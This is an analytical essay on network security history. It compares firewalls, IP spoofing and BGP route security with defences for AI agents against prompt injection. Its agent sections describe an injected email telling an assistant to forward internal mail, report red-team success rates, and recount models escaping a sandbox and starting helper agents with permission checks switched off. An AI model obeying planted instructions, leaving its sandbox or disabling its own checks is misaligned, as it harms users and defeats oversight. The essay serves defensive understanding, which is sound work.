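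The following year, Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that exploited flaws in all kinds of software had become the most common way in, at 31 percent of breaches. Eclypsium, a company that sells protection for network devices, reports from the same study that VPNs, firewalls, routers and switches were involved in 5 percent of breaches, up from 1.5 percent, partly because Verizon changed how it classifies cases. Edge devices are therefore a common way in, though far from the main one across all breaches. They may matter more to large, well-run organisations. The security chief of JPMorganChase said that half of the critical flaws the bank had dealt with in the past year were on perimeter devices.

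In February 2026, CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to remove edge devices that no longer receive security updates, including firewalls (Help Net Security, *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*). According to a summary of the order by SANS, a security training company, CISA explained that these devices attract attackers because they face the internet, reach far into the network and often connect to the system that manages everyone's logins. American agencies and Britain's NCSC warn in a fact sheet that state-backed attackers use such devices to break into networks and stay there.

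Replacing old equipment won't solve the whole problem, because supported products have flaws too. Paganini (2026) reported in *U.S. CISA adds Check Point, Arista VeloCloud Orchestrator, and F5 BIG-IP APM* that in September 2026 CISA added a flaw in a Check Point product to its list of flaws that attackers are known to be using. A month later, Jones (2026) reported in *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell* that an AI-enabled campaign against firewalls from Palo Alto Networks, another leading maker, had hit two dozen targets, some of them linked to the US government.

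### Did firewalls buy time or remove the pressure?

The perimeter and its replacement have very different dates.

| Weakness | Publicly known | Workable remedy | Remedy in general use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers can reach badly secured machines | 1973, in Metcalfe's memo | Firewalls, 1990–91 | About 1999 |
| An intruder behind the firewall can move freely | 1990, in Cheswick's paper | Zero trust: a design in 1999, proven at a large company by 2014 | Not yet |

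Firewalls spread within about a decade of becoming workable, but weakly protected internal networks are still common 36 years after Cheswick described them. One reading is that firewalls gave companies time by letting them join the internet in the 1990s before they had repaired every machine. Companies lacked the staff to make all those repairs first and had no way to fix many old programs. The other reading is that firewalls removed the pressure to make the repairs. Ingham and Forrest wrote that many organisations deliberately chose not to secure the machines inside, a risk that made sense only while the firewall kept attackers out. Firewalls also hid flaws in the internet's own protocols.

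The first reading is more convincing for the early 1990s. Administrators had worked without firewalls for the 15 years between Metcalfe's warning in 1973 and the Morris worm, and that exposure had not made them secure their machines. Universities, which often kept their networks open on principle, don't seem to have done better. Cheswick and Bellovin found that 90 percent of the hacker probes against AT&T came from such open communities, although that figure partly reflects how many curious students those communities had.

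The second reading becomes more convincing from about 1999, when a better design existed but most companies had little reason to pay for it. Many home computers, by comparison, connected to the internet with no firewall in front of them. The Blaster worm infected huge numbers of Windows machines in 2003, and only a year later Microsoft shipped an update that turned on a firewall in each one by default. Exposure led to a fix there, probably because one company could make it for everyone and was taking the blame. Inside a company network, the damage was less visible and the work of fixing it fell to many different people.

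Avolio's change of mind shows how firewalls went from a temporary measure to a permanent one. In 1994 he called them a stopgap, needed because so many services had poor security or none. Five years later he withdrew the remark, arguing that networks would always need something to control who may connect. He was right, but many of those insecure services were still running behind firewalls.

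## Can an AI agent be kept behind a perimeter?

A perimeter can limit what an AI agent does, but it can't keep hostile text away from the agent. A firewall can block most traffic, whereas an agent has reason to accept almost anything, because people want it to read emails from strangers, open unfamiliar web pages and act on them through the user's own accounts. An attacker's instructions arrive the same way as the material the user wants, so an agent that refused everything from outside would be safe from them but not very useful.

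### One email, three chances to stop it

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which covers how the company tested the model before release, describes a typical attack. An employee asks an assistant to summarise their inbox, and one email contains hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address.

1. The mail server accepts the email, as it should, since the company needs mail from strangers.
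2. The assistant fetches the inbox. A filter can inspect each email at this point and flag the hidden text before the model acts on it.
3. If the filter misses the text, the model may take it for the employee's own instruction and try to forward the messages. A permission check can refuse, either because this assistant has no right to send mail or because the address is outside the company.
4. If the assistant does have the right to write to outsiders, the software can still ask for human approval. The employee wanted only a summary and has good reason to say no.
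5. The messages leave, and nobody can call them back.

The filter has to recognise the attack in whatever words the attacker chooses. The permission check doesn't have to interpret the email, so rewording the attack won't get past it, but the check also stops the assistant from writing to a customer when the employee wants it to. Approval works only if the request shows the recipient and the content, and the employee reads it. Someone who approves 40 such requests a day will probably stop reading them. In Claude Code, a classifier now does part of this job by default, blocking actions that look dangerous.

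The attacker can also send the same email to many people, since it could work against any assistant that summarises it. If the attack works once in a thousand tries, an attacker who sends it to 10,000 inboxes can expect about ten successes.

### Filters and training

Anthropic filters at two points. A probe inspects material from outside before the model acts on it, and the classifier inspects the actions the model tries to take. Anthropic says an attack would have to defeat both independently. If each filter missed one attack in ten and their mistakes were unrelated, only one attack in a hundred would get through. But attackers don't choose their attacks at random, and they can keep whatever works. Defences that held against fixed attacks have mostly failed once attackers adapted to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found this with 12 defences, and *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses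 Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports the same from a separate test of eight.

Developers also train models to ignore planted instructions. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) explains that a model trained on a limited set of hand-written attacks may still fail against new ones, so Google trained Gemini on a much wider variety. Unlike filtering, training changes how the model responds to hostile text that reaches it.

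### How often attacks succeed now

Anthropic's September 2026 results for Fable 5.1 show how much a perimeter's success depends on the attacker. In the table, "filters" means the probes and, in the browsing test, also the classifier.

| Task | Attacker | Success without filters | Success with filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks, 37 scenarios | Known attacks, up to 15 tries | 1.0% chance that at least one try works | Not reported |
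| Coding, 40 scenarios | Software trained on the same scenarios, 200 tries each | 57% of tries, 38 scenarios | 13% of tries, 36 scenarios |
| Operating a computer through its screen, 14 scenarios | Software optimised on the same scenarios, 200 tries each | 0.07% of tries, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of tries, 2 scenarios |
| Browsing, 110 scenarios | Attacks developed against an older model, 10 tries each | 2.6% of tries, 10 scenarios | None |

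The security company Gray Swan ran the mixed test with 1,804 attacks that people had submitted in public competitions and that worked on several models. On a single try, 0.1 percent of attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1. After 15 tries, the rate was 9.2 percent for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24 and 53 percent for most others. So a company's choice of model makes a large difference to its risk.

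The coding test is harsher than most real attacks. The attacking software had practised on the test scenarios, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with every attempt. Still, the result shows that a filter may help little against a persistent attacker. The probes cut the success rate per attempt by more than three-quarters, but the number of scenarios in which the attacker got through at least once fell only from 38 to 36.

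Every successful attack in that test was on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in place of Fable 5.1 when a request triggers a separate safeguard against misuse for hacking. This happened to about 64 percent of the requests, which implies that nearly nine in ten attacks on the older model succeeded. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. That is a very good result, although the requests that triggered the safeguard may also have been the most dangerous. The misuse safeguard had weakened another safeguard, and Anthropic is working on how the two interact.

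Results against fixed attacks can make a model look safer than it is. The Decoder reported that Opus 5, another Anthropic model, might have solved prompt injection in browsers, because no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. In the September coding test, the trained attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 91 percent of tries without probes and 18 percent with them. Coding and browsing are different tasks, so the results can both be right, but neither measures what an attacker could do after practising against the browser product. The table's zero for Fable 5.1 has the same limit. Even if the 110 scenarios were a random sample of such attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 2.7 percent.

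Models are clearly improving, though. In Anthropic's February 2026 system card, as VentureBeat reported, one set of attacks succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on the first try without safeguards. By the 200th try, 57.1 percent had succeeded even with safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in late September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. Cheaper models are catching up too. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a large improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, which is meant for quick, repetitive work.

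In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, attacks typed directly into the chat rarely worked, but attacks that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). This matters for the email assistant because an injected email is outside content.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

Designers isolate programs on the assumption that some attacks will succeed, and the limits they set don't depend on recognising an attack. A sandbox is an environment in which a program can use only approved files and network connections. Permission limits restrict accounts and actions in the same way, for example by letting an assistant read a calendar but not change it.

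Under a widely used rule of thumb, no agent should combine three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can exploit it by planting an instruction in the untrusted content that makes the agent fetch a secret and send it to them. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack. For example, an agent that browses the open web can't leak private files it has no access to, and an agent that reads private files can't leak them if it can't contact anyone.

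A small company can apply the rule without understanding language models, but the rule excludes a lot. An inbox contains both private data and untrusted content, so an email assistant that reads it already has two of the three items, and the ability to send mail adds the third. A company could let the assistant write drafts and have a person send them, which is safer but saves less work. The third item is easy to overlook because an agent can communicate without sending a message, as in the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot, where loading an image was enough to leak data.

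The rule is mainly about theft, so it doesn't cover an agent that an attacker tricks into deleting files. Anthropic is stricter, warning that any agent that can both read private data and act on the user's behalf is exposed.

A limit also has to be set up correctly. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 records of past tests. That scan missed some of the tests with internet access, and the fourth case was discovered in August. A later search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. All four tests came from the same outside partner, whose mistake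 repeatedly defeated the isolation.

Agents may also find holes in a sandbox themselves. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, used a flaw in its sandbox to read files beyond it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. Its monitoring also caught very rare cases in which the model started helper agents with permission checks switched off, apparently to finish the user's task. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the next version was less inclined to leave its sandbox in controlled tests. Besides the break-ins and leaks by employees that worried a firewall's owner, an agent's owner has to worry about a skilled program looking for shortcuts from inside.

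### An AI tool behind Binance's perimeter

In late October 2026, North Korean hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in an operation that had begun in June. The company's account, reported in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), includes a fake interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's own internal AI tools. On 20 October the attackers used the AI tool to help reach two more engineers' computers.

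Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, thinks the only new part of the attack was that the victim had an AI tool for the attackers to use. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he pointed out that the other steps were familiar: a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials, and far too broad a permission to deploy software. "None of it required a model," he said. He called the attack the first large incident on the public record to raise the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools.

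His reading fits the history of perimeters well, since an internal AI tool may give intruders a way into many other machines, as trusted hosts did. An intruder who controls an engineer's computer may not need prompt injection, because the tool can't easily tell the intruder's requests from the engineer's. Filters that inspect outside material would miss those requests. Tighter permissions would help more, by limiting what the tool can do for any one engineer.

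It is less clear how much the AI tool contributed to the theft, because the attackers already had stolen credentials and an overly broad permission, and might have reached the other computers without it. The remedies are also fairly ordinary. Binance rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials (Cabral, 2026, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*). Segal recommends that people run unfamiliar code only in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards. This kind of sandbox would probably have contained any code from the fake interview.

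### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, tries to give agents an equivalent of the parameterised query that prevents SQL injection. It builds on a design by Willison that divides the work between two language models, as *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper on a later extension, explains:

1. A privileged model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted material. It writes a short program that sets out the steps of the task.
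2. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material. It can return a value, such as a summary or an address, but it can't use tools or change the steps.
3. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter applies a policy to the labels and either allows the action or denies it.

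The program for summarising the employee's inbox has three steps: fetch the emails, summarise them, and show the summary. It has no step that sends mail, and the hidden text can't add one, however the attacker words it.

Now suppose the employee asks the assistant to send the March accounts to the address in Ana's latest email, and an attacker has forged that email. Dividing the work between two models isn't enough here, because sending the accounts is part of the plan and only the address comes from the attacker. But the labels record that the address came from an email and that only company staff may read the accounts, so the policy denies the action.

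This guarantee is stronger than a filter's because it doesn't depend on either model detecting the attack. But it covers only actions, so the hidden text could still make the quarantined model write a false summary, and the employee might act on it. The policies also have to be right. If the label on the accounts lets anyone read them, the interpreter will send them to the attacker.

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents, while completing tasks at a comparable rate, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which applies the design to groups of agents, describes the loss of usefulness as "comparatively modest". It also reports that CaMeL was much more secure than three simpler defences: restricting the agent's tools, marking outside text as data, and repeating the user's request after that text.

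A benchmark average can hide which tasks suffer. If the employee tells the assistant to do whatever Ana asks in her email, the privileged model can't write the program, because the steps are in the untrusted text. CaMeL would have to refuse or involve the employee. Open-ended requests like this make personal agents attractive, but OpenAI advised users of its Atlas browser to avoid them. The security requirement itself makes the agent less useful for such requests, since a stranger who can choose the agent's next step can also misuse the agent.

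### Which defences repeat the firewall's bargain?

Filters have much the same strengths and weaknesses as firewalls did. A developer can add one quickly and it stops most attacks, but the model behind it can remain easy to manipulate, as Opus 5 did in the coding test. The danger is that companies will see good results with filters on and connect agents to more accounts, just as firewalls encouraged them to leave internal machines unsecured.

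There is reason to expect a better outcome this time. The owner of a firewall usually couldn't fix the software on the machines behind it, but a developer such as Anthropic makes both the filter and the model and can improve both. Anthropic also publishes attack success rates without filters, which lets customers see how weak the model is on its own and puts pressure on the company to improve it. Developers who don't publish such figures don't face this pressure, and a company that builds an agent on someone else's model is closer to the firewall owner's position.

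Sandboxes and permission limits also leave the model unchanged, but they are more useful because they reduce the damage when an attack succeeds. How much they help depends on where the checks are. A single sandbox that gives an agent broad access to everything inside is a traditional perimeter. Checking each action against what the user needs for the current task is closer to zero trust. This works better if services can tell an agent from its user, which new identity standards aim to make possible.

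Training and separation change the protected system itself. Training makes a model harder to fool but doesn't rule out any attacks, while CaMeL rules out some attacks for tasks whose steps the user can specify in advance. On the three dates, the weakness was publicly known in 2022, a workable remedy for part of it existed in 2025, and the remedy is not yet in general use. As with zero trust, the obstacle to adoption is that someone has to write a policy for every tool and decide who may read each document. The loss in usefulness may shrink sooner. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

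## Why did known weaknesses in internet protocols take decades to repair?

Engineers described flaws in the internet's protocols in the 1980s, and several are still unrepaired in late 2026. Some repairs protect people only when many networks adopt them, and a network that adopts one may mostly protect people on other networks. By contrast, a company that buys a firewall or builds its agent on CaMeL is safer whether or not anyone else does the same.

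### What Bellovin listed in 1989

In April 1989, five months after the Morris worm, Steven Bellovin published *Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite*. He looked for flaws that would remain even in perfectly written software, and ignored programming errors of the sort the worm had exploited. Many of the flaws came from misplaced trust. Machines accepted the source address on a packet as genuine, and routers accepted as correct whatever routing information other routers sent.

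Robert Morris, who later wrote the worm, had shown in 1985 how to abuse a forged source address. Suppose a server trusts a machine called T. The attacker sends the server a packet that carries T's address. The server replies to T with a number and opens the connection only if it gets the same number back. The attacker never sees the reply but could predict the number on Berkeley Unix, which raised it by a fixed amount every second and by half as much for each new connection. The attacker could open an ordinary connection, note its number and calculate the next one. As long as the attacker kept T from replying, for instance by flooding it with traffic, the server would run the attacker's commands as if T had sent them. Few people paid attention until the hacker Kevin Mitnick used the method in the 1990s against the researcher Tsutomu Shimomura, who then tracked him down.

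Fifteen years after the original paper, Bellovin reprinted it with comments in *A Look Back at “Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite”*. He thought the trend was good, since encryption was widely available for remote login, email and web browsing. Routing was the big exception, and in practice "still not securable". He explained that protocol flaws outlast bugs because a changed protocol usually has to keep working with all the machines that still use the old one.

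### Forged source addresses

Every packet carries a destination address and a source address. Routers need only the destination to deliver it, and the internet's designers never required anyone to check the source, so a sender can put in any source address.

In 1996 attackers used false source addresses to knock websites offline. *Network Ingress Filtering* (Ferguson and Senie, 2000) describes how the attack works. A server reserves memory for each new conversation and waits for the other side to reply. If the source address is false, the reply never comes, and thousands of these requests use up the memory. The attacker can change the address on every packet, which makes blocking addresses useless, or use the address of an innocent organisation, whose traffic the victim may then block. Bill Cheswick had removed a chapter on this kind of attack from his firewall book at the last minute, because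 he knew of no effective defence for the victim and didn't want to encourage attackers.

Ferguson and Senie's remedy, which they first published in 1998 and revised in May 2000, works at the other end. An internet provider knows which addresses it has given each customer. If a customer has the 256 addresses that begin with 204.69.207, the provider's router needs two rules:

- If a packet from this customer has a source address in that range, forward it.
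- If it has any other source address, drop it.

The check has to happen close to the sender, because a router further along the route handles packets from many networks and can't easily tell which addresses belong there. The filter doesn't stop a flood of packets with genuine addresses, but it makes their origin much easier to trace.

The provider has to set up these rules and keep them current, and a mistake can cut off a paying customer, especially one that also buys service from a second provider. The provider gets very little in return, because it can still receive forged packets from every network that doesn't filter. Luckie, Beverly and colleagues (2019) point out in *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* that the benefit goes to other networks and their customers.

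CAIDA, a research centre at the University of California San Diego, measures the result by having volunteers run a program that tries to send forged packets out of their networks. In the year to August 2019, 25.2 percent of the tested networks using IPv4, the older and more common version of the Internet Protocol, let at least some of them out. *Grey Rhino Warning* (2025) cites a CAIDA figure of 21.4 percent. In November 2026, CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing* showed 202 of 777 networks, or 26 percent, letting some forged packets out. That figure excludes tests run behind address translation, a common feature of home routers that often blocks forged packets by accident. The volunteers are not a random sample, so small changes mean little, but there is no sign of improvement in seven years.

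In January 2026, *Source Address Validation Deployment Status* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a far worse figure than CAIDA's, with no outbound filtering in 85.8 percent of the 2,648 IPv4 networks it could test. Some of its data comes from misconfigured devices that send forged packets back out of a network. That method can detect a network that doesn't filter but can't confirm that one does, so it inflates the percentage. CAIDA's figure is probably more accurate for networks in general.

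### Did anything persuade networks to filter?

Luckie and colleagues tried several kinds of persuasion and measured what happened.

- They sent 1,877 private emails to networks that had failed the test. The rate of repairs did not fall when they stopped, so the emails probably had little effect.
- From April 2018 they named such networks on public mailing lists for operators. Repairs rose from about 11 a month to 21.
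- Networks that had joined MANRS, a voluntary pledge on routing security, did no better than others. In tests likely to come from visitors rather than the operator, 25 percent of members' networks allowed forgery, against 22 percent of networks in general.
- The US National Science Foundation encouraged universities that applied for network grants to address the problem. The researchers saw no effect, though only 22 awards were involved.

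Public embarrassment was the most effective, but even then the researchers found almost 13 times as many unrepaired blocks of addresses as repaired ones.

Incentives explain only part of the delay. A network can also drop packets that arrive from outside with a forged internal source address. This protects the network itself, so self-interest should have made it common. Yet Wang and colleagues found no sign of it in two-thirds of the IPv4 networks they tested, and consistent use in only 4 percent. Many operators presumably don't know they are exposed. Luckie and colleagues often met operators who believed they had filtering everywhere but had never checked. They also found that new equipment regularly reopened the gap because manufacturers ship it with filtering off.

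They therefore concluded that only a change of default settings would reach the remaining networks. A good precedent comes from the 1990s, when attackers sent requests to every machine on a network at once, with the victim's address as the source, so that all the replies went to the victim. The networks that amplified these attacks had as little reason to act as those that allow forged source addresses today. Bellovin reports that the attacks became fairly rare once routers came with the feature that passed on such requests switched off.

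### False routes

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Each announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, and they pass the announcement on, adding themselves to the path. The protocol for this, the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), does not check whether a network has any right to the addresses it announces. When two announcements cover the same address, routers follow the one for the smaller block. A network can therefore take over part of another's traffic by announcing a smaller block of the other network's addresses.

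In 1997 a small American provider, known by its network number as AS 7007, accidentally advertised itself as the best route to most of the internet. Its staff switched the router off, but Bellovin writes that routing tables around the world took more than four hours to settle. On 24 February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a small block of YouTube's addresses, according to IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026). The announcement spread abroad, and much of the world lost YouTube for about two hours, according to Ayuda.LA's *RPKI in Latin America*. Both disruptions were accidental, but by 2004 spammers were already taking over address blocks on purpose, sending their mail and withdrawing the route before anyone could trace them.

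The remedy, which engineers standardised in 2012, is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI). The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed statement of which network may announce it and how small a piece that network may announce. Other networks can then compare each announcement with the signed statements. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Next Hop*, describe three possible results:

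| Result | Condition | Pakistan Telecom's announcement in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | A statement covers the block and permits this network and this size | No |
| Invalid | A statement covers the block, but none permits this announcement | If YouTube had signed |
| Unknown | No statement covers the block | What a check would have found without a signature |

A network that checks announcements can drop the invalid ones, but it can't safely drop the unknown ones, because many legitimate holders of address blocks have never signed. In February 2026 James Bensley told the NANOG mailing list, a forum for network operators, that dropping unknown announcements would require signatures for more than 95 percent of address blocks and was still years away.

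### More networks sign than check

Signing has grown quickly. In February 2026, 60.3 percent of IPv4 routes were valid, according to *Routing security in APAC* (2026) by APNIC, which allocates addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. By October, 70 percent of all routes were valid, up from 54 percent a year earlier, according to IPinfo. China probably accounts for much of the rise. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that China's coverage went from 4 to 81 percent in under four months as the national registry published statements for the country's main providers. One statement grew from 69 entries to 19,975.

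Checking is much less common. APNIC found it at 26.6 percent of the points it measured from, ranging from 61.3 percent in North America's registry region to 13.2 percent in APNIC's own. Signing carries little risk, but an operator that starts dropping invalid routes may cut its customers off from legitimate sites, because many invalid routes are mistakes by the rightful holder. In one such mistake, North Korea took its whole internet offline with a faulty statement.

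The 26.6 percent figure understates the protection, because large networks matter more than small ones. SIDN's *Adoption of RPKI/ROV security protocol progressing very quickly* reports that all the backbone providers already check routes, so a false route stops there even if the small networks below them do nothing. Kentik finds that invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet, though that is still a lot of exposure for a victim. Tian and colleagues traced the paths of IPv6 traffic towards address blocks with invalid announcements. About a quarter of the traces went only towards the invalid origin when there was no acceptable alternative route, compared with fewer than 10 percent when there was one. A network that checks routes can still have its traffic misdirected by one that doesn't, because it controls only which network receives the traffic next and can't see where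 that network sends it.

RPKI also covers only the end of the path. BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) describes two networks that attacked the address space of Chinese providers between June and October 2026. They began by claiming 13 blocks as their own. From 19 July they left the true owner at the end of the path and invented a connection in front of it, at one point for 1,294 China Mobile blocks. Checking the owner doesn't expose such a route as false. The change came just as China was finishing its signatures, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the signatures caused it.

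A newer kind of statement lists which providers a network uses, so others can spot an invented connection. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) found such statements for about 0.5 percent of networks early in the year. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* put the share at 2.5 percent by July.

### Why encrypted login spread quickly

In the early 1990s, people mostly logged in to remote machines with tools that sent their passwords unencrypted, or with Berkeley's trusted hosts, which needed no password. In 1995 Tatu Ylönen, a researcher in Finland, released SSH after an attacker collected passwords on his university's network. SSH encrypts the whole session and checks the server's identity with a cryptographic key. In 2004 Bellovin described encrypted remote login as widely deployed.

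Both ends of the connection need SSH, but the same organisation usually controls both, so it could adopt SSH without waiting for others. An administrator could install it on one server in an afternoon, protect that server's passwords from the first day, and leave the old tools running until everyone had switched. An earlier system, Kerberos, also used encryption to prove who was logging in, but it needed a central server that shared a key with every machine, whereas SSH was useful with only two machines. SSH did not stop attackers from guessing weak passwords.

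To illustrate the difference, suppose there are only two networks and any repair costs its adopter 1 unit. SSH saves the adopter 3 units. Source filtering saves the *other* network 3 units. Route security saves each network 3 units, but only if both sign and check. The table shows what one network gains or loses.

| Repair | It adopts alone | Both adopt | Only the other adopts | Neither adopts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
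| SSH | +2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Source filtering | −1 | +2 | +3 | 0 |
| Route security | −1 | +2 | 0 | 0 |

A network is better off adopting SSH whatever the other network does, but it is always better off not using source filtering, because it gets 0 rather than −1 if the other network doesn't filter, and 3 rather than 2 if the other does. Both networks therefore choose not to filter and get 0, though each would get 2 if both filtered.

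Route security is a coordination problem. A network that adopts it alone loses, but once the other network has adopted it, joining is worth 2 and staying out is worth nothing. Adoption can therefore stall for years and then accelerate once enough large networks have started. This fits the record fairly well. Signing spread quickly after the backbones began to check, while source filtering, which is never worthwhile for a network however many others adopt it, has not spread further. But the table leaves out some factors. Some large providers, including Comcast and AT&T, filter throughout their networks even though the table shows no advantage in doing so, and SSH was also easier to install.

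| Weakness | Publicly known | Workable remedy | Remedy in general use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdroppers can read login passwords | 1967, in Ware's paper | 1995, SSH | By 2004 |
| Senders can forge source addresses | 1985, in Morris's report | 1998, filtering by providers | Not yet |
| Networks can announce addresses they don't hold | 1989, in Bellovin's paper | 2012, RPKI | Signing by 2026, checking only in part |

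The first row shows that a repair with good incentives can still arrive late. Passwords were exposed for 28 years before SSH. Good incentives shortened only the time SSH then took to reach general use, which was nine years at most. Filtering is still not in general use 28 years after it was published.

### Who gains from securing agents?

The protocols that connect AI agents also began with gaps in authentication, but their makers started closing them within months. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to give agents a common way to use outside tools and data. The first specification left authentication out of the core protocol and let each pair of programs arrange its own. In March 2025, a revision gave tool makers an optional method based on OAuth, an existing standard that lets a user give one service limited access to another without sharing a password.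 In June, another revision tied each access token to a particular server so that a malicious server could not use the token elsewhere.

Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol in April 2025 so that agents from different companies could find one another and hand over tasks. Each agent publishes a "card" that lists its skills and how to log in to it. An unsigned card is an unverified claim, much like a BGP announcement. Google added optional signatures that summer.

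Standards bodies are now working on identity and permissions for AI agents. In February 2026 NIST launched an initiative on agent standards, and its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents, limit what each one may do and trace an action back to the person who authorised it. At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, one group is developing a way for automated programs to sign their requests to websites, and other participants have drafted extensions of OAuth for agents. The OpenID Foundation, an industry body for login standards, is working on how users delegate authority to agents.

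These repairs differ in who benefits.

| Repair | What one adopter gains alone | Closest older case |
|---|---|---|
| Require a login on one's own tool servers | Strangers can't use the tools | SSH |
| Give one's own agents narrow, short-lived permissions | A hijacked agent does less damage | SSH |
| Sign an agent's requests to outside websites | Little, until many sites check | Route security |
| Stop one's own agents from harming outsiders | Little directly; outsiders gain most | Source filtering |

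Companies have good reason to make the first two repairs now. If they don't, the cause is more likely to be ignorance or the work involved than a lack of incentive. Signing requests, however, needs large companies to start it. A few developers run most of the popular agents and a few companies host much of the web, so they could do this much as the backbone networks did for routes.

Containing their own agents is the safeguard developers have the least incentive to adopt. Before the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI watched the agents that did its internal work more closely than the ones it was testing. The incentive explanation predicts this, though one case doesn't prove it. Developers do have one reason to act that careless networks lack, which is that people may find out who they are. Luckie and colleagues argue that if victims could trace forged packets to a particular network, the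 damage to its reputation would already be a strong incentive to filter. The subpoena and the lawsuit against OpenAI came only after it had identified itself. Reliable agent identity would make such consequences more likely and so give developers a selfish reason to protect outsiders.

Criminals, however, won't sign their agents' requests truthfully, and a website can refuse unsigned agents only when nearly all the honest ones sign. Operators have the same problem with unsigned routes. Identity also doesn't show whether an agent is doing what its user wants, because an agent that has obeyed a prompt injection still has a valid signature. Bellovin made this point about email in 2004, arguing that proving who sent a message doesn't prove that the sender had permission to send it.

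## Why did certification and liability change so little for so long?

Source filtering spread poorly because a network that pays for it mostly protects others. Software makers have a similar problem, since a company that ships insecure software saves money while its customers bear most of the damage. Governments can respond by testing products before sale or by making sellers pay for harm. The United States began grading products in the early 1980s, with disappointing results. Makers escaped most liability, and the EU did not rewrite its law until 2024, with the new rules applying only from 9 December 2026. The biggest improvement in between came when Microsoft's customers lost patience after several years of worms.

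### Grading computers before sale

The US Defense Department wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. In 1972 an Air Force panel estimated that the lack of a machine secure enough for this cost $100 million a year. The department paid contractors to build such machines, but in the late 1970s it turned to commercial products already on the market. It planned to publish criteria, grade products against them and count on vendors to aim for high grades. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) is a participant's history. Lipner reviewed the criteria before publication and later led Microsoft's work on secure development.

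The evaluation centre opened inside the NSA in 1981. The criteria, known as the Orange Book for the colour of the cover, came out in August 1983. NIST (1985) dates the final version to December 1985. The table simplifies the grades and counts the evaluations in Lipner's history, including repeat evaluations of new versions.

| Grade | What the system had to do | Evaluations, 1984–98 |
|---|---|---|
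| D | Nothing in particular | None listed |
| C1 | Let users control who can read their files | 1 |
| C2 | Also log each user's actions and clear old data from reused storage | 32 |
| B1 | Label files by classification and enforce the labels | 28 |
| B2, B3 | Do the same with a more rigorous design | 11 |
| A1 | Also have a mathematically verified design | 4 |

The most important step was from C2 to B1. At C2 the owner of a file decides who may read it. From B1 upwards the system enforces the file's classification whatever the owner wants, so a program that has read a secret file can't copy it into a public one. The centre expected vendors to start at C2, move quickly to B1, and then build the more secure systems the military needed.

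By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or higher. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security system that year because the market was too small, and IBM gave away a B2 system instead of continuing to sell it. Lipner attributes the scheme's failure more to the lack of buyers than to the slow reviews that critics often blame. Commercial customers didn't want enforced labels, and in a Navy experiment, a system with them was almost unusable for email between people with different clearances.

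Vendors also had trouble predicting their grades. A draft of the criteria had named IBM's RACF, an add-on that controlled access to files on mainframes, as a C2 candidate. In 1984 RACF got only a C1, apparently because it didn't guarantee that a new file would contain no data from deleted ones. The drafters had worked together for years and shared an understanding of terms such as "named objects", but the evaluators had to work from the text, and the final version had no examples. From 1985 vendors and evaluators argued about what the criteria meant in an online forum that collected more than 2,500 entries. Evaluators also demanded design documents even for low grades, so vendors paid people to write ones that their own programmers didn't use.

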